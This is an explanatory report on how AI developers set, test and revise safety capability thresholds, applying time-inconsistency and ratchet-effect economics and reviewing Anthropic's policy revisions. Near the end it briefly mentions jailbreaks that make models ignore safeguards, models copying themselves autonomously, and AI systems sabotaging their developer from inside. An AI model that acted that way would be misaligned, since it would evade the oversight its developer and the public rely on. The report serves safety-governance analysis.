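# Changing AI safety thresholds after developers report their results

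## How AI safety thresholds are set, tested and changed

An AI safety threshold is a stated level of danger at which the developer of an AI model must take extra precautions, such as strengthening safeguards, tightening security, delaying release or halting training. Most thresholds in use are *capability thresholds*, which are defined by something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network on its own. Developers publish these thresholds in *safety frameworks*, policies that link each threshold to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own.

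A *risk threshold* is the amount of expected harm considered too much, measured in deaths or dollars a year. It is closer to what people worry about, but tests can't measure expected harm directly. Lawmakers also use *compute thresholds*, which are amounts of computing power, to define which models a law covers. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide by practitioners who design cybersecurity tests, recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds, because experts who look at a result should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the line.

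The research organisation METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The signatories promised to publish a framework and to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Each company still chose its own thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues' paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describes the result as ad hoc and hard to compare.

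METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework as of December 2025. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had a provision for updating the policy, including the three without capability thresholds.

### From threshold to duty

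Work on a threshold starts before there is a model to test. In the order Gekker and colleagues lay out, the first step is to settle which decision the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. The second is to build a threat model, which describes who might do harm with the system and how. The designers use it to work out which abilities would make the critical difference to such a person, and only then decide what level of ability is dangerous and how to test for it.

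Gekker and colleagues work through the example of software developers who are employed at critical infrastructure and attack it from within. These people already know how to program and know the site, so a test of general programming skill would reveal little. The ability to move from one machine to others inside the network matters far more. One possible threshold is therefore that a model can write code that does this and is highly likely to escape standard security software. The researchers want experts to agree on such a threshold while they design the test, because disputes do much more damage after the results are in than at the design stage.

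OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good guide to what happens once a model exists. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The general term for such a score is a *cut-off score*. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. It also reviews a separate report on the planned safeguards and judges whether they reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

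A score above the cut-off does not by itself oblige OpenAI to do anything. The company makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the test was. If it concludes that a model has reached the level it calls High, it must have security controls in place during development and safeguards before deployment. At the next level, Critical, it needs safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. Until it has specified which safeguards would be enough, the listed response is to halt further development.

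Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. A model should reach an alert threshold before it reaches the critical level. When it does, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means safeguards. A model that has reached the critical level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before its general release to outside users.

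OpenAI's cybersecurity results illustrate this sequence. In one of its tests, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High, before any formal finding. It later rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for a model named Astra. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical.

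### Four things that can change

A standard-setter (whoever can write or amend the rule) can change four separate things, all loosely called "moving the threshold". Each change can alter what a developer must do for the same model.

| What changes | Cyber example | What a tightening would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold's wording | Attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Counting attacks on weakly defended targets too |
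| The test | A capture-the-flag exercise | Giving the model better tools and more attempts, so that more of its ability shows |
| The cut-off score | The score that signals a possible High | Lowering that score |
| The required safeguard | Protection of the model's files against theft | Demanding a higher level of security |

Google DeepMind's latest revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, changed a safeguard but not the wording of the cyber threshold, which is identical to what Anterola and colleagues quote from version 3.0 of September 2025. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the new version raised the recommended security for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". The "plus" stands for added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The revision also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are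 significant but not severe, though it did not set one for cyber.

A change in the test is harder to see from outside. Scores depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. With no change to the framework's text, the same model could fall short of a cut-off in March and pass it in June because testers had found better tools for it.

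Developers can raise or lower cut-off scores, and Google DeepMind can do so even after a model has reached them. If the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold as part of its response plan. It may also adjust alert thresholds when progress is so fast that the safety margin looks too small. Both changes are reasonable for an early-warning system, but they mean the company may respond to a reached threshold by changing it, without adding a safeguard.

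OpenAI also allows itself to loosen its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

Making a rule stricter means lowering the cut-off on a test of dangerous ability, where a high score indicates greater danger, but raising it on a test of safety. If *s* is the model's score on a test of dangerous ability and *c* is the cut-off, the duty arises when *s* ≥ *c*, so a standard-setter tightens the rule by lowering *c*. Given the two capture-the-flag scores above, a hypothetical cut-off of 80% would have applied the duty to neither model, one of 50% to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only, and one of 25% to both.

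OpenAI sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard it identifies. Suppose a filter must block 95% of harmful requests before OpenAI will rely on it. Raising that threshold to 99% would make the rule stricter. Raising a capability threshold makes the rule looser, because a model can then be more capable before stricter duties apply. It is clearer to call a change *tightening* if the same result now triggers stricter duties, and *loosening* if it now triggers milder ones.

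### Two cyber thresholds compared

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as any number. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what attackers could manage without generative AI.

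Google DeepMind's version 3.1 appears to be its latest. OpenAI's version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be still in force, because Anterola and colleagues used it in July 2026 and OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

Anterola and colleagues think that the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, and a sufficiently capable model would presumably reach both. But the same capability can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra damage would follow.

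The model of expected harm that Anterola and colleagues use makes the gap easy to see. For each type of attack, expected yearly harm is

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm per success. The harm due to AI is this quantity with the model available minus the same quantity without it, added up over all types of attack.

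In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a model automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in business software. Without the model, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. With it, they make 30,000 attempts and 2% succeed, for a total of $600 million, or $500 million in added harm. The model seems to meet OpenAI's wording because it automates these tasks. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's wording depends on what counts as "severe scale". If that meant $1 billion a year in added harm, the model would fall below the threshold. If each successful attack cost $3 million instead, the added harm would be $1.5 billion, and the same model, with the same test scores, would exceed it.

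Estimates of this sort are rough. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they present their own parameter values as illustrations. An outcome-based threshold therefore depends considerably on the judgment of whoever makes the estimate. OpenAI's staff don't have to make this calculation under its wording, but they still have to decide what "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" mean.

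The mismatch can probably also occur in reverse. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold is vague and depends on "automating", when AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work. Such a model could add severe harm, which is Google DeepMind's test, but arguably miss OpenAI's. The objection slightly overstates the text's limits, because OpenAI introduces its examples of automation with the word "including", which leaves room for other ways of removing a bottleneck, though someone inside OpenAI would have to decide to count them.

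### Who sets thresholds and who only measures

AI developers set most capability thresholds themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each write their own thresholds, choose the tests and cut-off scores, and judge the results. Anthropic's policy has had no cyber category since February 2026.

Legislatures and regulators decide when legal duties apply, but so far they have mostly let companies set the capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The statute itself sets the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities,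 including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

OpenAI addresses these laws separately from its own safety policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal duties and depends on the compute thresholds in the law. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, and OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A model can therefore fall under both the legal thresholds and OpenAI's own, and OpenAI can change only its own.

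Outside *evaluators* test models but do not set binding limits. The best known are METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their findings can embarrass a developer or change its mind, but the company makes the decision. OpenAI commits to working with third-party testers when it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group considers any independent expert opinions it requests along with other information.

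The tests themselves also lack the standing of a technical standard. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that a standard ordinarily comes from expert consensus, often with approval from a recognised body. AI evaluations are often described in the language of standards without going through that process, and the companies that build and sell the models are among the main designers of the tests. Anterola and colleagues complain that many of the tests are also proprietary, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They propose common minimum thresholds with a shared method of measurement, which outsiders could audit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI similarly proposes capability thresholds common to all developers, who could go beyond each one only after proving that their safeguards are sufficient.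 OpenAI expects that interpreting the standards will still "require some degree of judgment".

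## Why a threshold chosen in advance may not be kept

Because standard-setters can revise their thresholds, a developer that reports a test result has to guess which threshold will apply to its next model. Economists have studied this kind of guess since the 1970s, mainly for taxes, inflation and factory targets. They found that people can have good reason to doubt a promised policy even when the government promising it is competent and sincere and wants the best for everyone.

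### Time inconsistency

A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is the best plan when its maker adopts it, but the maker will predictably prefer to depart from it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, analyzed this problem for governments that choose economic policy one period at a time. They called a policy *consistent* if the government's choice in each period is the best one available, given what people have already done and that it will make its later choices in the same way. They showed that such a policy typically leaves society worse off than a well-chosen rule that the government cannot revise.

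One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses are built, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will never build the dams and levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they are there, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

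Patents are another example. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to withdraw the patent so that anyone can make it. But if a government did this regularly, people would soon invent less.

Tightening or loosening an AI safety threshold after developers report their results can be a mistake. Tightening it resembles withdrawing a patent, because the government takes away the reward after the inventor has already done something useful. Loosening it resembles building levees after threatening not to, because the government drops the threat once carrying it out has become expensive.

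The general argument needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, *x*₁ and *x*₂ people's decisions, and *S* the benefit to society, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so *x*₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes *x*₁ as fixed. It picks the policy at which

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) = 0.

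A government that could choose both policies at the start, and stick to them, would instead pick the π₂ at which

∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂π₂) + (∂*x*₁/∂π₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

The extra term measures how the policy people expect later changes what they do now, and how much that change matters to society. By the second period people have already acted, so the government leaves this effect out. The two choices are the same only if the extra term is zero, either because people ignore future policy or because their early decisions make no difference to *S*. For AI, π₂ is next year's threshold and *x*₁ is what a developer reports this year. Developers look ahead and evaluators care what they report, so there is no reason to expect the term to be zero.

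Kydland and Prescott noted that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. The policymaker in their model considers the whole future, but nothing makes next year's policymaker count the effect of its choice on decisions that people take this year. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where there are no conflicts of interest to explain why citizens complain about their government.

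### The ratchet effect

In these examples, the government knows as much as the public does. But AI developers usually know more about their models than evaluators do, and a test result reveals some of that knowledge.

Economists first studied this situation in centrally planned economies. A factory that beat its production target was likely to get a higher target the following year, so its manager had a reason to produce less than the factory could. This is called the *ratchet effect*. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who weighs the reward for a good year against the tougher targets that will follow. The planner in his model raises targets by a formula the manager knows, so it never breaks a promise.

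In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983; journal version 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole dropped the known formula because real planners rarely commit to one. In their model a firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a bonus scheme for one period, observes the firm's output, and then designs the scheme for the next.

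An efficient firm that produces as much as suits it reveals that it is efficient, and the planner then sets terms that leave it with no surplus. If the firm produces only as much as an inefficient one would, it loses some of its bonus now but gets better terms later, so it weighs the lost bonus against the later gain. Efficient firms always hide their efficiency when the lost bonus is small enough, never do when it is large enough, and sometimes do when it is in between.

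The planner can discourage hiding by raising the first-period bonus. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about costs, Freixas and colleagues found that the best first-period bonus is at least as large as it would be with only one period. The planner may have to pay extra for honest performance because it can't promise not to exploit that performance later.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved a stronger result for firms whose efficiency varies along a continuous range. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what each project cost and can't promise to ignore the first cost when setting terms for the second period. Under these conditions, no first-period payment scheme, however generous, makes every type of firm reveal its efficiency.

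The proof shows that a firm always gains by slightly understating its efficiency. A firm that reveals its efficiency exactly earns no surplus in the second period. Suppose it passes itself off as less efficient by a small amount *d*. Because it was already making its best first-period choice, its first-period loss is roughly proportional to *d*², while its second-period gain is proportional to *d*. If *d* is 0.1, *d*² is only 0.01, and as *d* shrinks, the loss becomes smaller relative to the gain, so the gain is larger when *d* is small enough.

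If the regulator could commit itself, its best policy would be to offer the same scheme twice and ignore what it learned the first time. This is an awkward promise for an AI evaluator, because it would be ignoring evidence about how safe a model could be.

Laffont and Tirole also pass on a story about garment workers at Levi's, who hid inventory so as not to look too productive.

### Why a well-meaning evaluator tightens

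Suppose an evaluator tests AI models for safety and can also change the cut-off score. Today's outside evaluators lack that power, but a regulator could have it. The evaluator wants models to be as safe as possible and does not want to trick anyone.

Before the first round of tests, the evaluator wants developers to exceed the minimum standard and show that they have. It knows that the prospect of a stricter standard would discourage them, so it sincerely promises not to change the standard.

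Then a developer reports a high score. The evaluator now knows that the developer can achieve more than the standard requires, and a stricter standard would make the next model safer. The evaluator had held back because tightening the standard would discourage the developer from reporting a high score, which outweighed the safety benefit. But the developer can't take back its report, so tightening can no longer discourage it, and the evaluator now has reason to tighten.

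Caring more about safety doesn't help the evaluator keep the threshold it promised, and probably makes it harder. Anyone who defended the promise would have to explain why the public should accept a less safe model than the developer is known to be able to build. The developer can predict this before the first round and will choose its score accordingly.

The same reasoning applies to tests of dangerous ability, except that a developer would hold back by showing less of what its model can do.

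### An example with two rounds

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer takes a safety test in two rounds, and a higher score means a safer model. The standard is 60 points in both rounds, which the developer can meet at no extra cost. Scoring 80 costs 2, but a developer that does so voluntarily gains 4 in reputation, for a net gain of 2. If the evaluator sees a score of 80, it may require 90 in the second round. Reaching 90 costs 5 and brings no reputation gain, because the score is required.

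| What happens | Developer, round 1 | Developer, round 2 | Developer's total | Evaluator's total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator keeps 60, and the developer scores 80 twice | 2 | 2 | 4 | 160 |
| The developer scores 80, and the evaluator then requires 90 | 2 | −5 | −3 | 170 |
| The developer scores 60, then 80 in the last round | 0 | 2 | 2 | 140 |

The evaluator's best outcome is 170 points. But a developer that expects the stricter standard won't score 80 in the first round, because that would leave it with −3 points instead of 2. It scores 60, waits until the evaluator can no longer tighten the standard, and then scores 80. The evaluator ends up with 140 points, 20 fewer than it would have had by keeping its word.

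The developer doesn't have to be sure that the evaluator will tighten. Let *p* be the probability that it does so after seeing an 80. A developer that reports 80 gains 2 in the first round. In the second it gains 2 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 5 with probability *p*. Its expected total is

2 + 2(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 4 − 7*p*.

Holding back yields 2, so reporting 80 is better only when 4 − 7*p* is greater than 2, which requires *p* to be below 2/7, or about 29%. An evaluator with a 70% chance of keeping its promise therefore gets the same score of 60 in the first round as one certain to break it.

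The fraction 2/7 puts numbers on the comparison that Freixas and colleagues describe. Hiding lowers the developer's payoff by 2 in the first round. If tightening is certain, hiding raises it by 7 in the second, because the developer gains 2 instead of losing 5. Kydland and Prescott made a similar point about economic policy, where the problem arises even if people have only a partial idea of what the government will do.

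To get an 80 in the first round when tightening is certain, the first-round reputation gain would have to rise from 4 to more than 9. The developer would then gain more than 7 immediately. After the later loss of 5, it would still have more than the 2 it gets by hiding.

An outside observer would see nothing wrong with the 140-point outcome, because the record wouldn't show the 20 missing points. The developer passes both times and even improves, and the evaluator never raises the standard because no developer gives it a reason to. The theory is therefore hard to test, since a standard that has never moved might mean that developers trusted the evaluator or that they hid what they could do.

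Kydland and Prescott describe a similar outcome for inflation. A government free to create surprise inflation is tempted to use it to lower unemployment. Because the public expects this, inflation rises but unemployment doesn't fall. The evaluator's freedom to tighten the threshold likewise leaves it worse off, and it never gets to use that freedom.

The evaluator loses more when there are more rounds. With three rounds, the developer's best strategy is to score 60, 60 and then 80, so the evaluator gets 200 points instead of a possible 240. The developer scores well only in the last round, and AI developers have no obvious last round.

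### What the example takes for granted

The evaluator in the example does not require 90 from a developer that has shown only 60, because some of these developers can't do better and would drop out, taking their models beyond the evaluator's reach. This choice makes sense only if there are enough such developers. Suppose a share *s* of developers could reach 90, the rest can reach only 60, and a developer that drops out contributes no points. In the last round, requiring 90 of everyone yields an average of 90*s* points per developer. Keeping the threshold at 60 yields 80*s* + 60(1 − *s*), because the developers that could reach 90 score 80 voluntarily. Requiring 90 is better only if *s* is above 6/7, or about 86%.

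Above that share, the evaluator will demand 90 regardless of what a developer has shown, so hiding ability no longer helps. An able developer would end with −3 if it scored 80 first and −5 if it scored 60 first, so it would report 80. The evaluator would get 170 points from each able developer and lose the others.

Similarly, in Freixas and colleagues' model, the planner may deliberately drive out "lame ducks" to learn more about the efficient firms. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, studied an employer and a worker who may deal with each other indefinitely. When both are extremely patient, the outcome depends on how likely the worker is to be productive. If the worker is unlikely to be productive, the employer offers terms that suit both productive and unproductive workers, and never learns which type the worker is. If the worker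 is likely to be productive, the employer dismisses the unproductive type at the start.

The same reasoning generalizes the 29% figure. Let *q* be the probability that the evaluator demands 90 from a developer that has shown only 60. Hiding then yields 2 − 7*q*, and reporting 80 is the better choice when *p* − *q* is below 2/7. The extra risk of a stricter standard after a good result discourages reporting. A 50% chance of a stricter standard does not discourage reporting if every developer faces it regardless of its score.

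The example also assumes that the developer loses more than 5 by leaving the market. If it lost only 3, it would leave if faced with the stricter standard, and the break-even probability would rise from 2/7 to 2/5, or 40%. More importantly, an evaluator that foresaw this would have no reason to demand 90, because it would get nothing in the second round, compared with 80 points if it left the standard alone. A developer can therefore trust the promise more if its threat to leave is believable. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found in experiments that labour market competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect.

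But in Laffont and Tirole's model, easy exit lets a less efficient firm pose as a more efficient one, collect the first-period payment and quit before the tougher terms apply. An AI company might similarly spend heavily on one impressive safety result to help a launch, without intending to meet a stricter standard later.

Discounting weakens the incentive to hide, because the penalty for a good result comes later than the reward. If the developer values a gain next round at a fraction *δ* of the same gain today, it does better by reporting 80 when *p* × *δ* is below 2/7. The break-even probability of tightening is about 32% when *δ* is 0.9 and 57% when *δ* is 0.5. A developer with *δ* below 2/7 will report 80 even if it is sure the evaluator will tighten. A company that needs a successful launch this quarter to raise money may be in roughly this position.

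A stricter standard may also be less burdensome than in the example. If meeting the 90-point standard left the developer with any net gain, it would report 80 in the first round, since that brings 2 immediately and hiding brings only 2 later. Ordinary companies provide some evidence of this. *The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, reports that managers' targets rose after good results. But the managers who had done well found the next year's targets easier, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. The study therefore rejects the ratchet effect for these managers. For AI, a rising cut-off score doesn't by itself show that developers have a reason to hold back. It also matters whether the new score is harder for them to reach, and it may not be if safety methods improve faster than the standard rises.

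Reputation could also discourage hiding more than it does in the example. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with a worker in an earlier model by Bengt Holmström. That worker tries to look able because competing employers base future pay on past performance. AI companies also have customers and investors to impress. In the example, the reputation gain lasts only one round. If it lasted into the second round and outweighed the burden of the stricter standard, reporting would be worthwhile.

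### When the evaluator can measure ability itself

A developer benefits from hiding how well it could score only if the evaluator has to rely on what the developer chooses to show. Suppose the evaluator can test a model thoroughly and find out that the developer could reach 90, whatever score it reports. The developer then faces the stricter standard even if it holds back in the first round, so it might as well score 80 in that round and gain 2.

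The ratchet effect disappears in this case, but time inconsistency remains because the developer still has to decide whether to create the ability. Suppose that scoring above 60 requires a new safety method, which the developer must pay to invent before the first round. If the developer trusts the evaluator to keep the threshold at 60, it expects the method to earn 4 over the two rounds, so the method is worth inventing if it costs less than 4. If the developer expects to hide its ability until the last round, the method earns 2. But if the evaluator can see the ability and will raise the standard for any developer that has it, the method earns −3, and the developer is better off not inventing it. The developer then scores 60 in both rounds, and the evaluator gets 120 points.

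On these illustrative numbers, better measurement leaves the evaluator with less than the 140 points it got when the developer could hide. The same problem arises in the patent example, where the inventor has no secret to keep but the government will want to withdraw the reward once the invention exists. Independent testing is still valuable for other reasons, but it can't replace a standard-setter's ability to keep its word.

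Few outside evaluators are likely to know everything a model can do, since even a developer's own tests can miss some of its capabilities.

### Why the evaluator can't simply promise

Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who could commit would always want to, because at worst it could promise to do what it was going to do anyway. They suggest several reasons why planners seldom manage to commit. The planner can rewrite its schemes at will, so a promise may not be believable. A successor may not feel bound by it. Detailed plans are expensive to draw up, and a fixed plan would have to anticipate what the planner might learn later. Laffont and Tirole add that new technologies can be impossible to describe in a contract in advance.

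All of these difficulties apply to AI, and new information is probably the most serious. An evaluator may discover between rounds that a type of attack is more dangerous than anyone thought, and it should not ignore that. Tightening the standard for this reason need not discourage reporting, as long as the stricter standard applies to every developer whatever its score, so that *p* and *q* rise together. But developers often can't tell why the evaluator tightened the standard. If it does so shortly after a good result, it will seem to be punishing that result, even if it had a different reason.

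A more modest promise, to share information by a set date, can fail for a similar reason. Choi (2024), in *I'll Tell You Tomorrow*, considers an employer who is still finding out whether it wants to promote a worker. The employer commits to tell the worker by a certain date how good the chances are, which helps persuade the worker to stay. But if only the employer can see the information, an employer who has become pessimistic still has a reason to sound hopeful on that date, because it loses nothing if the worker waits. A regulator that promised to say by June whether it would tighten the threshold could face the same temptation, unless others could check what it had learned.

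Some formal work on AI regulation avoids the problem by letting the regulator set rules only once. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a regulator announces minimum safety levels. The company that builds a general-purpose model then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and a specialist company adapts the model for a particular use. Weak rules for the specialist alone can reduce safety, because the general-purpose company leaves the safety work to the specialist. Suitable minimums for both companies act as a commitment device and improve both safety and performance. If the regulator could instead raise the minimums after seeing what the general-purpose company had invested, that company would have to allow for this when deciding how much to invest, and the benefits might be smaller.

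In the two-round example, the evaluator and the developer are separate parties. Most capability thresholds today are promises that developers make about their own conduct, and developers are more often tempted to loosen them. A company that says it will halt development at a certain threshold may gain trust, and perhaps lighter regulation, while its models are far below that level and the promise barely restricts it. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has already had those benefits, and halting would mean losing revenue and falling behind its competitors. Its leaders may have been sincere when they wrote the threshold, but they now face a different choice, as the government does in the flood plain example once the houses have been built.

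## Which threshold revisions since 2023 broke a commitment

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks. When a developer loosens a threshold that its models are approaching, outsiders can't tell from the edit alone whether it gave in to the temptation that the theory predicts or learned that the threshold was in the wrong place.

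### Four questions about a revision

Four questions help to tell these cases apart.

1. *Was there a commitment?* Developers can amend all of these frameworks, and some contain an escape clause, a stated condition under which the developer may set a promise aside. A promise that its maker can amend is still a commitment if breaking it is costly, for example because employees and customers would lose trust. A developer that uses an escape clause as written breaks no promise.
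2. *Did the reviser already know the relevant results?* A developer that has no idea how a model will score can't be fitting the rule to the score.
3. *Would the reviser have written this response into the rule in advance, had it foreseen the result?* If so, the new wording carries out the original plan better than the old wording did.
4. *Does the change apply to a model that the developer has already tested, or only to later ones?* A change for later models only leaves the terms of the first test intact.

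Suppose a developer promises to halt training if a model scores 50 or higher on a test of dangerous ability. A model scores 55, and the developer continues training. If the test counted some failed attempts as successes and the true score is 45, the developer is correcting a measurement and has kept its promise. If new research shows that a model only becomes dangerous at 70, the developer would have set the threshold there at the start had it known.

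If the developer breaks its promise to halt because halting would cost a year's revenue, as everyone expected when it made the promise, the plan was time-inconsistent. The same is true if it gives in to foreseeable pressure from an investor or a government. If it couldn't have foreseen the pressure, it has still broken its promise, but the original plan was not obviously a bad one.

Published documents usually show whether a developer made a commitment and which models a change applies to. Finding out what the developer knew is harder, and finding out what it would have written years earlier is harder still. Dates can show that a developer probably knew a result when it changed a rule, but not that it changed the rule because of the result.

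### The replication threshold of 2024

Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model showed signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help (autonomous replication). Version 2.0, from October 2024, loosened the policy by turning this threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic runs further tests and speeds up its preparations, but stricter safeguards no longer follow automatically.

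People disputed whether the original score had been a threshold or only a "yellow line", an early warning set below the real one. Anthropic's own explanation supports the view that it was a threshold. The company wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that it had previously treated these abilities "as a trigger for increased safeguards". It had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that abilities at that level did not require ASL-3, the next of its AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more capable.

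Anthropic had already run tests of autonomy when it made this change. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had also replaced the test tasks named in the old policy, although that policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment first. It thought the new tasks better measured the level it had in mind, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. But it also stated in October 2024 that none of its models had reached a potentially harmful threshold. If that is right, no result had yet triggered the duty that Anthropic removed. Anthropic based the change on how dangerous the ability is, and it would presumably have set a different threshold in 2023 if it had held this view then, so the change looks more like learning than time inconsistency.

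Two smaller changes in the same revision look worse, because in both cases Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, finished one round three days late, and then extended the interval to six months. It had also promised a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning before a model six times larger in scale became dangerous. In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, and the new policy dropped the sixfold figure.

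Anthropic had reasons for both changes. Quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and its methods could not support a confident prediction about a six-fold increase. It disclosed the lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. A company could have learned both things only by trying to follow the rules, so these are probably cases of learning too, though Anthropic broke the letter of its policy before changing it.

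### Two changes before the first ASL-3 safeguards

In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explicitly withdrew its commitment to define its tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It decided "not to maintain" this commitment because dangerous abilities don't group neatly into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all of its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

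The same version also added thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research into two levels. These additions partly served the purpose of the old promise because they described what would come after ASL-3. But the promise had been about tests for dangerous abilities, and the additions only described the abilities.

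Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards. This time Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

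Its definition of "sophisticated" is broad, covering any insider who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required robust controls against other employees, but no longer against the insiders best placed to steal the weights. The revision weakened the required safeguard without changing the capability threshold.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger that called for ASL-3. For weapons, it worried that many people would get access to an unguarded model. This was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For automated AI research, it worried that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

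All of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2 when it published version 2.2, so the wider insider requirement lapsed before it applied to any of them. The company was probably far along in testing its next model, given how soon the ASL-3 announcement followed. But its stated reasons for the change depend on who might steal a model and why, not on any test result, and Anthropic could have thought of them in 2024.

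This makes it harder to say that Anthropic learned something new. It may have thought harder about the threats once it had to build the defences, or it may have found that it couldn't meet the wider requirement in time. The published record fits both explanations. Anthropic broke no procedural rule and called the revision minor, but it withdrew a promised protection just before that protection would have applied.

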